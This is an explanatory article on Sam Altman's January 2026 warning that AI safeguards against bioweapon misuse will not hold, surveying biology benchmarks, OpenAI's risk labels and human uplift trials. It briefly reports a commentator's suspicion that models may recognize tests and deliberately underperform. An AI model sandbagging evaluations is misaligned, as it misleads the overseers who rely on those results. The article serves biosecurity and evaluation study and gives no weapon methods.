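# Sam Altman's January 2026 warning about AI and biological attacks

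## What Altman said at the town hall

On 26 January 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a room of software developers that AI models had become good at biology and that the methods companies use to stop people misusing them would not last much longer. He added that biology was "a reasonable bet" for what might go visibly wrong with AI that year. He was answering one question in an hour-long public session in San Francisco.

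OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Altman has run it since 2019, and before that he headed the start-up investor Y Combinator. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks by itself. That text includes a lot of biology, from school textbooks to journal articles, so a general-purpose model learns the subject without anyone setting out to teach it. Researchers also build biological design tools, AI models that learn mainly from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, but Altman was talking about general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

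A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, that someone uses deliberately to cause harm. Bioterrorism usually means the use of such a weapon by a group or an individual rather than a state. An attack counts as AI-enabled only if help from an AI system mattered to the outcome. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both medicine and harm, so a company cannot remove it from a model without making the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

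OpenAI had raised the subject before. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected its next generation of models to significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, even for people with no scientific background. OpenAI stepped up safety testing in response. Specialists use the term uplift for how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a product that completes tasks with many steps, and treated it as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous abilities, a model reaches that level if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to the OpenAI report quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). By January 2026,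 Altman doubted how long safeguards at the model could hold.

### The event

Altman announced the session on X the day before. In the post, which the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2026) reproduced, he called it "an experiment and a first pass at a new format" and said OpenAI wanted feedback as it began work on a new generation of tools. The livestream began on YouTube at 4 pm Pacific time on Monday 26 January. Developers could send in questions beforehand, according to a preview by the financial news service Benzinga, which mentioned complaints about rising costs and rapid changes of model as background. OpenAI posted the 59-minute recording on 27 January. The notice on its developer forum, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, describes the questioners as builders "from across the AI ecosystem", using the industry's term for people who make products with AI.

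One of them, a student named Luan Nguyen, writes in *OpenAI Townhall* that the event took place at OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district. His university group, Next Lab, also reports in *Our Student Walked Into OpenAI Headquarters* that he attended a town hall in San Francisco.

Altman talked about whether cheap code would put engineers out of work, the falling price of AI, computers in kindergartens (which he opposes), and the poor prose of recent GPT-5 models, which he blamed on OpenAI's own choices. Only one answer dealt with biology. It was easy to miss, so few people wrote it down, and those who did recorded different parts of it. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (Gairola, 2026) led with the company's staffing plans. A user on OpenAI's forum said their favourite moment was a request to sign in to other services with a ChatGPT account. Nguyen's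 long account of the day never mentions biology.

### The biosecurity answer

Biosecurity is protection against the deliberate misuse of organisms and toxins, whereas biosafety concerns accidents. Two English-language accounts contain most of what Altman said about biosecurity. *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (Stellar Moments, 2026) is an unsigned digest of the recording, and *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) is a report for the trade publication SecurityBrief. Both quote some of his sentences and paraphrase the rest.

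Altman began by saying that AI models are "quite good at bio". He then turned to how developers currently try to prevent anyone from getting help designing a pathogen. They restrict who can use the models, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying that this strategy "isn't going to work for much longer".

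Altman said the change the world needs in AI security "is to move from one of blocking to one of resilience". He used "blocking" to mean preventing misuse at the model, by limiting access and stopping harmful requests. Resilience is society's ability to detect, withstand and recover from an attack that nobody prevented. Tarre quotes him asking for a "society-wide effort" to build the infrastructure for it, rather than relying on "labs that we trust to sort of always block" the right things. This is an unusual statement from the head of OpenAI, which is one of the labs doing the blocking.

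Altman explained the change with a comparison borrowed from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fire brought people great benefits, then began to burn down their cities. Cities first responded with restrictions, which correspond to blocking in the comparison. Altman mentioned that the word "curfew" dates from that time. It comes from the Old French for "cover the fire", an evening signal to damp down household hearths. Later, societies kept using fire but wrote fire codes and developed flame-resistant materials, which correspond to resilience.

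Altman also said that AI can aid defence by helping researchers design countermeasures and improve detection, although governance and infrastructure would have to adapt. If something were to go "visibly really wrong for AI this year", he said, "bio would be a reasonable bet for what that could be".

### Six claims in one answer

Altman's answer mixed forecasts, a recommendation, and statements about what models can do. These need different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept some while rejecting others.

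1. **Models are "quite good at bio".** This is a claim about ability, and a loose one. A model might score well in examinations, plan an experiment competently or guide a beginner at a laboratory bench, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The gap between the examination and the bench is largely one of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Altman gave no scores. Earlier in the same session he did say that scientists with access to a special internal version of GPT-5.2 were telling OpenAI, for the first time, that the models' scientific progress was "no longer super trivial". That was a remark about science in general, and a modest one.

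2. **AI will be a real problem for bioterrorism.** Neither Tarre nor Stellar Moments quotes Altman in those words, but the rest of his answer depends on the idea: there would be little point in worrying about failing classifiers if the help they hold back made no difference. The test here is uplift. A model can know a great deal of biology and still provide little of it, if a determined person could find the same material in a library, or if the real obstacle is laboratory work that no text can do for them. It also matters who gets the help. A novice who gains a great deal may still fall short of a working weapon, whereas an expert who gains a little may not.

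3. **Restricting access and using classifiers will not work for much longer.** Altman set no date. Nor do the accounts spell out the way he expected blocking to fail, and there is more than one. People may find ways past the safeguards of a particular company. Or the safeguards may hold while someone else releases an equally able open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. OpenAI can do something about weaknesses in its own classifiers. It can do very little about a rival's download page. Restricting access, for its part, can mean refusing a capability to everyone or offering it through trusted access, under which vetted users such as biodefence researchers get abilities that the public does not.

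4. **The world should move from blocking to resilience.** This is a recommendation, so no measurement can settle it alone. Altman's phrase "from one of blocking to one of resilience" sounds like replacement, but his complaint about trusting labs always to block fits a milder reading, in which blocking continues and stops being the only serious defence. The distinction has practical consequences, because a government that took the stronger reading would spend less effort on safeguards that might still stop some attackers. OpenAI has since put out a plan of its own, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, in which resilience depends on public-health institutions and manufacturing capacity as well as on laboratories and international cooperation. The same theme runs through OpenAI's summary of a separate panel with Altman, where the speakers asked for investment in biosecurity defences,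 cybersecurity and systems for reporting incidents. Some measures sit awkwardly between his two words. Synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on what a customer orders and who the customer is, tries to prevent an attack, yet it works outside the model and does not depend on any AI company.

5. **AI also helps defenders.** This is compatible with everything above, since a single model can assist both sides. What counts is which side gains more, and how soon. A faster design for a vaccine protects nobody until a factory makes it and a clinic delivers it, and Altman's remark that infrastructure must adapt seems to grant as much.

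6. **If something goes visibly wrong in 2026, biology is a reasonable bet.** The sentence is conditional. It does not say that a biological disaster was likely in 2026, and it gives no odds that anything would go wrong at all. Suppose someone put the chance of a visible AI disaster that year at 10%, and thought that biology would account for 30% of such disasters. For that person biology would be a perfectly reasonable bet, and the chance of a visible biological disaster would be 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. (The figures are only an illustration; Altman offered none.) "Visibly" narrows the claim too, since it leaves out harm that nobody notices or nobody traces to AI. "Bio", on the other hand, is wider than "bioterrorism" and could take in an accident.

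The case for resilience rests mainly on the claims that AI models give bioterrorists real help and that companies cannot keep blocking it. If both are true, society needs some protection that doesn't depend on the companies. Someone who doubts the first claim could agree that classifiers will fail and not be very worried, while someone who accepts it but expects blocking to work for another decade would spend the money on better classifiers. The bet about 2026 only makes the recommendation more urgent, and the argument for resilience could be right even if nothing biological goes wrong that year.

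Altman also talked that afternoon about the danger of trusting AI agents too early. When someone asked about the most underestimated way for agents to fail, he said he had given OpenAI's coding agent full control of his computer within two hours of resolving never to do so, and warned that people would "sleepwalk into something" this way. His emphasis continued to vary over the year. In June he co-signed a letter to Congress asking for stronger safeguards against biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). By September he named loss of control over AI and concentration of power as the two biggest risks (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

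### Where the accounts differ

Stellar Moments attributes the biosecurity question to a Stanford researcher in that field. Tarre names no questioner, so his report neither confirms nor contradicts this. There is some reason for caution about the Stanford detail. Stellar Moments also says that "a Vietnamese high school student" asked which skill matters most, and that Altman replied that people should become "high agency". Nguyen reports getting the same advice when he asked a question, but he was then a member of a student network for American campuses and an associate at Next Lab, part of Arizona State University. If both accounts describe the same exchange, Stellar Moments probably got at least one questioner wrong. That does not undermine its quotations, some of which closely match Tarre's on other subjects, such as hiring and the work of engineers.

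The differences in wording matter more because they change how strong Altman's claim appears. Two further versions show how much the wording can vary. An English article on Longport, an investment platform, has evidently been through a Chinese translation, because it calls Altman "Ultraman", the Japanese television hero whose Chinese name is written with the same characters as his. A Substack writer reportedly wrote that Altman called the merger of AI with biological weapons a major threat and said current safety systems were possibly inadequate, but the original post does not turn up in searches.

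| Account | On present safeguards | On biology as a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar Moments | Restricting access and using classifiers "isn't going to work for much longer" | "A reasonable bet", if something goes visibly wrong in 2026 |
| Tarre | Blocking and filtering will not scale indefinitely as powerful models spread | A growing concern for OpenAI; the bet does not appear |
| Longport | The strategy must shift from blocking to overall resilience | Altman is "very anxious"; biology is the "greatest hidden danger" |
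| Substack writer | Possibly inadequate | A major threat |

Tarre's paraphrase on safeguards is the mildest of the four. It is close to a truism, since few people would claim that any filter will scale indefinitely. "Not for much longer", by contrast, is a forecast that events can prove wrong. Tarre also gives a reason that Stellar Moments does not, the spread of powerful models, which suggests that Altman was thinking of more than the weaknesses of OpenAI's own classifiers.

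Longport's article, by contrast, overstates the warning. Altman said biology was a "reasonable bet" if something goes wrong, which can mean it is one candidate among several. The article drops that condition and ranks biology as the "greatest" danger. It also refers to "biological safety", probably because Chinese uses one term for both biosafety and biosecurity, so an English reader could think the warning is about laboratory accidents.

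The Substack paraphrase overstates the threat Altman described. "Major threat" is unconditional, and a "merger" of AI with biological weapons suggests a new kind of weapon, when Altman was worried about people using a model to help design a pathogen. The paraphrase also understates his concern about safeguards, describing them as possibly inadequate when he said they would stop working before long. His wording implies that he thought they still worked to some extent in January 2026.

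## How good AI models are at biology

Altman's remark that AI models are "quite good at bio" could mean that they answer experts' questions well, that they can plan laboratory work and find out why it failed, or that they can run experiments through automated equipment. The evidence is strongest for answering questions, where the best models have outperformed specialist virologists, and more mixed for planning. Well-equipped laboratories have reported a few impressive results from automated experiments.

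Researchers test these abilities in several ways. Question-and-answer tests use questions whose answers experts have already settled. They are easy to repeat on each new model, but they cover only knowledge that someone can write down and mark. To test planning and troubleshooting, researchers give the model a protocol that went wrong, or the records of a real project, and ask what to do about it. This is closer to a scientist's daily work, although it involves no physical lab work. Connecting a model to laboratory robots shows whether its ideas work on real material. It reveals little about what a person could do alone with a chatbot, because the robots do the handling that beginners find hard.

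### Answering experts' questions

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work in virology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with that model, virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. To get a question right, a model or person must select every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for good or harm, but left out openly hazardous material.

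SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists and gave them questions in their own specialities. They averaged about 22% with internet access. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44% and outscored 94% of the experts.

Strict marking explains much of why the specialists averaged only 22%. Suppose each question had five statements and a person judged each one independently. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get only 22% of the questions entirely right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while someone who judged 90.5% correctly would score 61%. All-or-nothing marking therefore makes a gap in knowledge look wider than it is. The gap in this example is still large, because the stronger candidate makes little more than a third as many mistakes as the weaker one.

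Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The newest figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released as its flagship on 17 November, scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was also at the top of the chart. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT-v2 as well, a revised version of the test that makes it harder to reach the right answer by a shortcut, which is some evidence that the high scores reflect knowledge of virology rather than skill at multiple choice.

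GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens, but worse on general molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a set of written questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio calls these "mixed changes" and found no distinct step up in ability. Experts score under 15% on World-Class Biology, while GPT-5.5 scored 53%. One expert beat GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions, so some of the human comparisons rest on very few answers.

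Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals, because companies train their models to decline some questions in this field. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 55.8% on the VCT when OpenAI marked its answers in the ordinary way. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, put the same model at about 58%. OpenAI's upper estimate, which counts each refusal as correct, is 63.1%. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from different counting methods. The gap between the model and the experts remains under all three methods.

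Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its Fable 5 model "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" and can give operational support on others. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound capable, but Anthropic made this claim while explaining why it had restricted the model so heavily that professional biologists could not yet use it for research. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers nine companies over more than three years, also shows that leading models have passed the expert baselines and that their scores are still rising.

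### Planning and troubleshooting

The VCT includes many troubleshooting questions, but they are tidier than real projects because the virologists who wrote them had already decided what information mattered. To see how GPT-5.5 handled open-ended work, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. They gave one version a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have copied the plan. The result is striking, but it is a single case, and the scientists judging it knew they were talking to an AI model.

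SecureBio also tests models as agents, which use software tools to complete a task instead of just answering questions. ABC-Bench has three such tasks, in which agents design DNA or write code for a laboratory robot. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24%, and leading models matched or beat them. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert but sometimes made basic mistakes, such as indenting code incorrectly. It reasoned about biology better than it used the tools.

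AI models look less capable in a test from September 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An agent received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next step. The researchers marked its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored lower, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the lowest at 18.4%.

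The agents usually understood the earlier experiments but made mistakes in choosing what to do next. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Reilly and colleagues conclude that only human experts make this kind of choice reliably today. Their scoring may be a little hard on the agents, since a sensible alternative to the laboratory's decision would lose marks. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the margins of error are also wide. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48% of the criteria met, so even its upper end is below half.

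### Running experiments with robots

OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have gone furthest in letting a model run experiments. They connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out instructions sent through software. The task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique uses the machinery of cells to produce proteins without growing living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots prepared them and measured how much protein each one produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch.

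OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. With very little human intervention, it cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. The trade publication R&D World gives the new cost as $422 per gram, which implies an earlier cost of about $700. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% increase in protein per litre.

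This work is useful, and it supports Altman's claim better than an examination score can, because it tested whether the mixtures produced cheaper protein. But the result is narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations "significant". The $422 figure is for one standard protein, which glows, so a machine can measure the yield from its light. Few problems in biology can be measured so clearly and quickly, and few laboratories can test thousands of variations at a time. A conventional optimisation program might also have made progress with a search on that scale, so we cannot tell from the 40% how much GPT-5's knowledge of biology contributed.

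Two smaller results support this. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 devised changes that made a protocol for molecular cloning, a routine way of copying DNA, 79 times as efficient, though that figure depends heavily on how good the original protocol was. SecureBio tested one answer from ABC-Bench in a real laboratory, where a robot followed a protocol written by an AI model and assembled the intended DNA correctly. This addresses an obvious objection to the benchmark, that a protocol could score well without working in a laboratory.

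OpenAI has since tried a longer task, though only in simulation. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, without human guidance after it started. The same work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulated facility was well resourced. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be a cause for concern.

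### What "High capability" means

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how to respond to results like these. A model reaches the High level if it can help novices create known threats, and it must then have stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level, which is above High, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

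OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, a month after its forecast, while acknowledging that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, and did the same in August for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It gave GPT-6 Astra the same classification in September 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which sets out OpenAI's current position, also classifies GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as High.

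The GPT-6 Astra card shows how OpenAI reaches the decision. The company assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it gives the model four tests of these. It then compares each score with a threshold based on how well experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
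| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in widely published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

By OpenAI's count, GPT-6 Astra passed three of four tests, but one of those passes is doubtful. In the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the model fell well short of the threshold on the answers it gave, and passed only because OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct. Counting refusals this way is reasonable for setting an upper limit on what the model might know, but it is a poor estimate of the model's actual knowledge. The test it failed had questions about mistakes in widely published protocols. It passed a similar test on unpublished protocols, partly because experts found those harder, which lowered the threshold.

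OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies with people might change this. Elsewhere in the same document, it simply writes that the model "reaches" High. The GPT-6.2 announcement, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also uses firmer wording, stating that the models "meet" the threshold. Someone who read only the summaries could easily think OpenAI had proved that the models reach High. According to Mowshowitz, scores on the High-level tests fell slightly between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

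Failing to rule out a danger is very different from showing that it exists. A model that did badly on written questions about failed experiments would probably be a poor coach for a beginner, and OpenAI would have good grounds for saying it was below the High level. If the model does well, OpenAI loses those grounds, but the result doesn't show that a beginner would succeed with its help. The beginner might misjudge what they see under the microscope, or fail at something that no written question covers. Only trials with human participants can directly test whether beginners would succeed.

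Taking precautions on this basis can still be right. If there were a one in five chance that a model could guide a novice to a weapon capable of killing thousands, few people would want OpenAI to wait for proof. But the label is then a safety decision and adds no evidence about what models can do. OpenAI has used the label repeatedly since ChatGPT Agent, but it has relied on much the same kind of test each time, so the repeated labels are not independent confirmations.

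Models are further from the Critical level. OpenAI now uses four tests for it, in which models predict the results of mostly unpublished biological experiments. GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four. On one test, which involved predicting how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect the protein's function, its best score was 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without biological safeguards would devise new threats when given open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical label but is not confident, partly because he suspects that models may recognize when they are being tested and deliberately underperform.

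### Whether test scores predict real work

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer show whether a new one is better. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and its test on unpublished protocols, and is considering retiring both. More fundamentally, many scientists question whether a high score carries over to the laboratory at all. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* says that most benchmarks "measure what models know, not what they can do". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

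OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Its *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says that real research "rarely looks like a single fact-recall question", because scientists have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do with incomplete evidence. In November, OpenAI published another benchmark, BioBasicsBench, which contains 100 routine laboratory tasks. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which can hide how ambiguous ordinary results are.

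SecureBio's fullest reply comes from Seth Donoughe, who ran its AI group until he left for the research organisation RAND. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, he agrees that the present kind of test is nearing the end of its usefulness. Experts write the questions and other experts check them, so once a model knows more than all of them, nobody can reliably mark its answers. He proposes having models predict the results of new experiments, then checking the predictions against those results. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level already work roughly this way. Donoughe admits that the method can't be used to judge a new theory or a promising direction for research, whose value may take years to become clear.

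He is less willing to concede that tacit knowledge limits what models can do. When SecureBio studied the question closely, he writes, scientists tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He infers that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He also warns that society should prepare for the possibility that AI will soon do nearly all the cognitive work of scientists. The essay gives no figures for these findings, and SecureBio, which supplies tests to all the leading AI companies, has some stake in the idea that written tests measure what matters. Still, the experts' low scores on the VCT fit at least his claim that scientists overestimate their abilities.

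His argument is stronger on models' knowledge of biology than on their judgement. The agents in LabBench had enough biological knowledge to choose well, but usually chose badly until somebody gave them a hint. An experienced scientist could supply that hint without thinking about it, while a novice might not realise that the agent needed one. The same model could therefore be much more useful to one user than to another, even though its benchmark score would be the same. Donoughe himself says that measuring a model alone can mislead, and wants researchers to study scientists and models working together.

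## Whether AI help makes an attack more likely

Altman's case for resilience assumes that AI models give bioterrorists real help. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that models know biology. In tests at a computer, novices with a model have done far better than novices with only the internet. In the one large laboratory trial of novices, those with a model were no more likely to finish the work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published one on that scale with the stronger models of 2026.

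### What uplift measures

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and outside specialists, defines uplift as how much a model's help increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, "relative to public tools alone".

To measure this increase, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many in each group succeed. They compare groups because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time under both conditions. They can report the result as a ratio or as a difference, which can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both threefold, but among a hundred people the first adds two successes and the second adds sixty.

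Uplift also depends on who is using the model, so a result for one kind of user is a poor guide to the others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and defences, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical ability still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States already have specialists, so their relative gain may be small, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with good laboratories and private data. Similarly, a trained biologist has less to learn than a novice and may need only a little help.

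### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI makes an attack more likely runs as follows:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm with biology.
2. Lack of skill stops many of them.
3. AI models supply the skill they lack.
4. Other obstacles do not stop them instead.

If all four premises are true, better models increase the number of successful attacks, or at least the chance of one. Trials with human participants can test only whether models supply the skill. Assessing the other premises requires historical evidence, intelligence reports and judgement.

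### People who want to cause mass harm

Such people almost certainly exist. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Soviet Union very likely produced working biological weapons in large quantities, and that its leaders meant to use them in a major war with the United States. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also tried to build biological weapons.

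The main objection is that people who want to carry out a biological attack are extremely rare, and capable ones are rarer still. Moulange agrees that lack of intent is an important barrier, but he warns against treating a low number as zero. The public can't tell how low the number is, because governments keep what they know about foiled attempts secret. Moulange cites public testimony to a US Senate committee by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who said that classified evidence, which outsiders cannot check, shows a desire to use biological weapons strategically.

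Few people try to carry out biological attacks, which limits how many AI could add. AI could still make an attack more likely if it could replace laboratory training. Far more people lack that training than have it, so an attacker could come from a much larger population.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand how pandemics might start. Anthropic connected the cases with "state actors of concern", but wrote that they were not evidence of an imminent threat and that intent is hard to determine. The cases show that some worrying users are trained researchers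 backed by institutions, whereas most of the trials have studied beginners working alone.

### Whether lack of skill has stopped attackers

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. Moulange says that the cult made basic mistakes, such as using a harmless vaccine strain of a pathogen, and that AI could help a group avoid some of them today. This supports the argument that AI help makes an attack more likely. But Aum already had members who could read scientific papers, so its failure also suggests that an organisation can have the information and still be unable to use it.

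In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with decades of expertise and legitimate access, and he would have had little to learn from a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct danger because they can get around checks on identity and authorisation, and because safeguards built into AI models do less to stop them.

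People who doubt that AI will make attacks easier often point to tacit knowledge. A novice can read that a culture should look healthy without being able to recognise a healthy one. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, write for SecureBio that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Earlier researchers, they note, distinguished three kinds:

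- **Weak tacit knowledge** is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually doesn't.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is muscle memory and other bodily skill.
- **Communal tacit knowledge** belongs to a team whose members depend on each other's expertise.

Jia and colleagues instead rank skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the easier skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

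This usefully corrects the idea of a single barrier. The comparison with students is less convincing, because students have teachers and colleagues and don't have to hide what they are doing. Researchers can find out by experiment how far an unsupervised beginner can get, and they did so in one of the trials below.

### Trials of planning

The first controlled studies found no clear benefit from AI help. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. RAND published a similar exercise the same month, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a model. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference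 between the two sets of plans had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the model had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials with a different result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Plans written with help from Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures.

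According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), this trial had only eight to ten people in each group, and the consultancy Deloitte marked their plans against a detailed rubric. With groups that small, one or two unusually able participants can change the average a lot. Anthropic itself calls trials like this "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It still gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

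Amazon's trial was much larger and found no material uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts, of whom about 140 worked on biology and the rest on chemical, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some wrote a plan with only a search engine, some with an AI model that had not yet been released, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts rated each plan without knowing whether the model had been used.

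To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon changed the model before wider release. In biology, the experts judged the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's in 19% of cases, but they gave the assisted plans an average chance of about 7% of delivering a weapon and 2.6% of causing mass casualties.

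Amazon's rule is strict, so a model could give some help and still not meet it. The two companies also tested different models and marked the plans differently. Amazon's result is less vulnerable to chance because its numbers are larger, but it applies to only one model, which the paper does not name. Anthropic's finding is still a warning sign about Claude Opus 4, though it is based on only a handful of people.

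A more recent planning trial adds little evidence. In November 2026 the company Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, by asking a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but says that the results were not statistically significant and included one extreme value. The trial also compared the models only with each other, so even a reliable result would not show how either compares with a search engine.

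### The laboratory trial

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Small pilot studies had tried to measure how much AI helps people with lab work, including one by Anthropic in 2024 with eight participants. Anthropic saw no benefit, but even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which left little room for a model to help.

The non-profit Active Site ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI tools. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These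 models had no safety classifiers, so a poor result could not be due to classifiers blocking answers.

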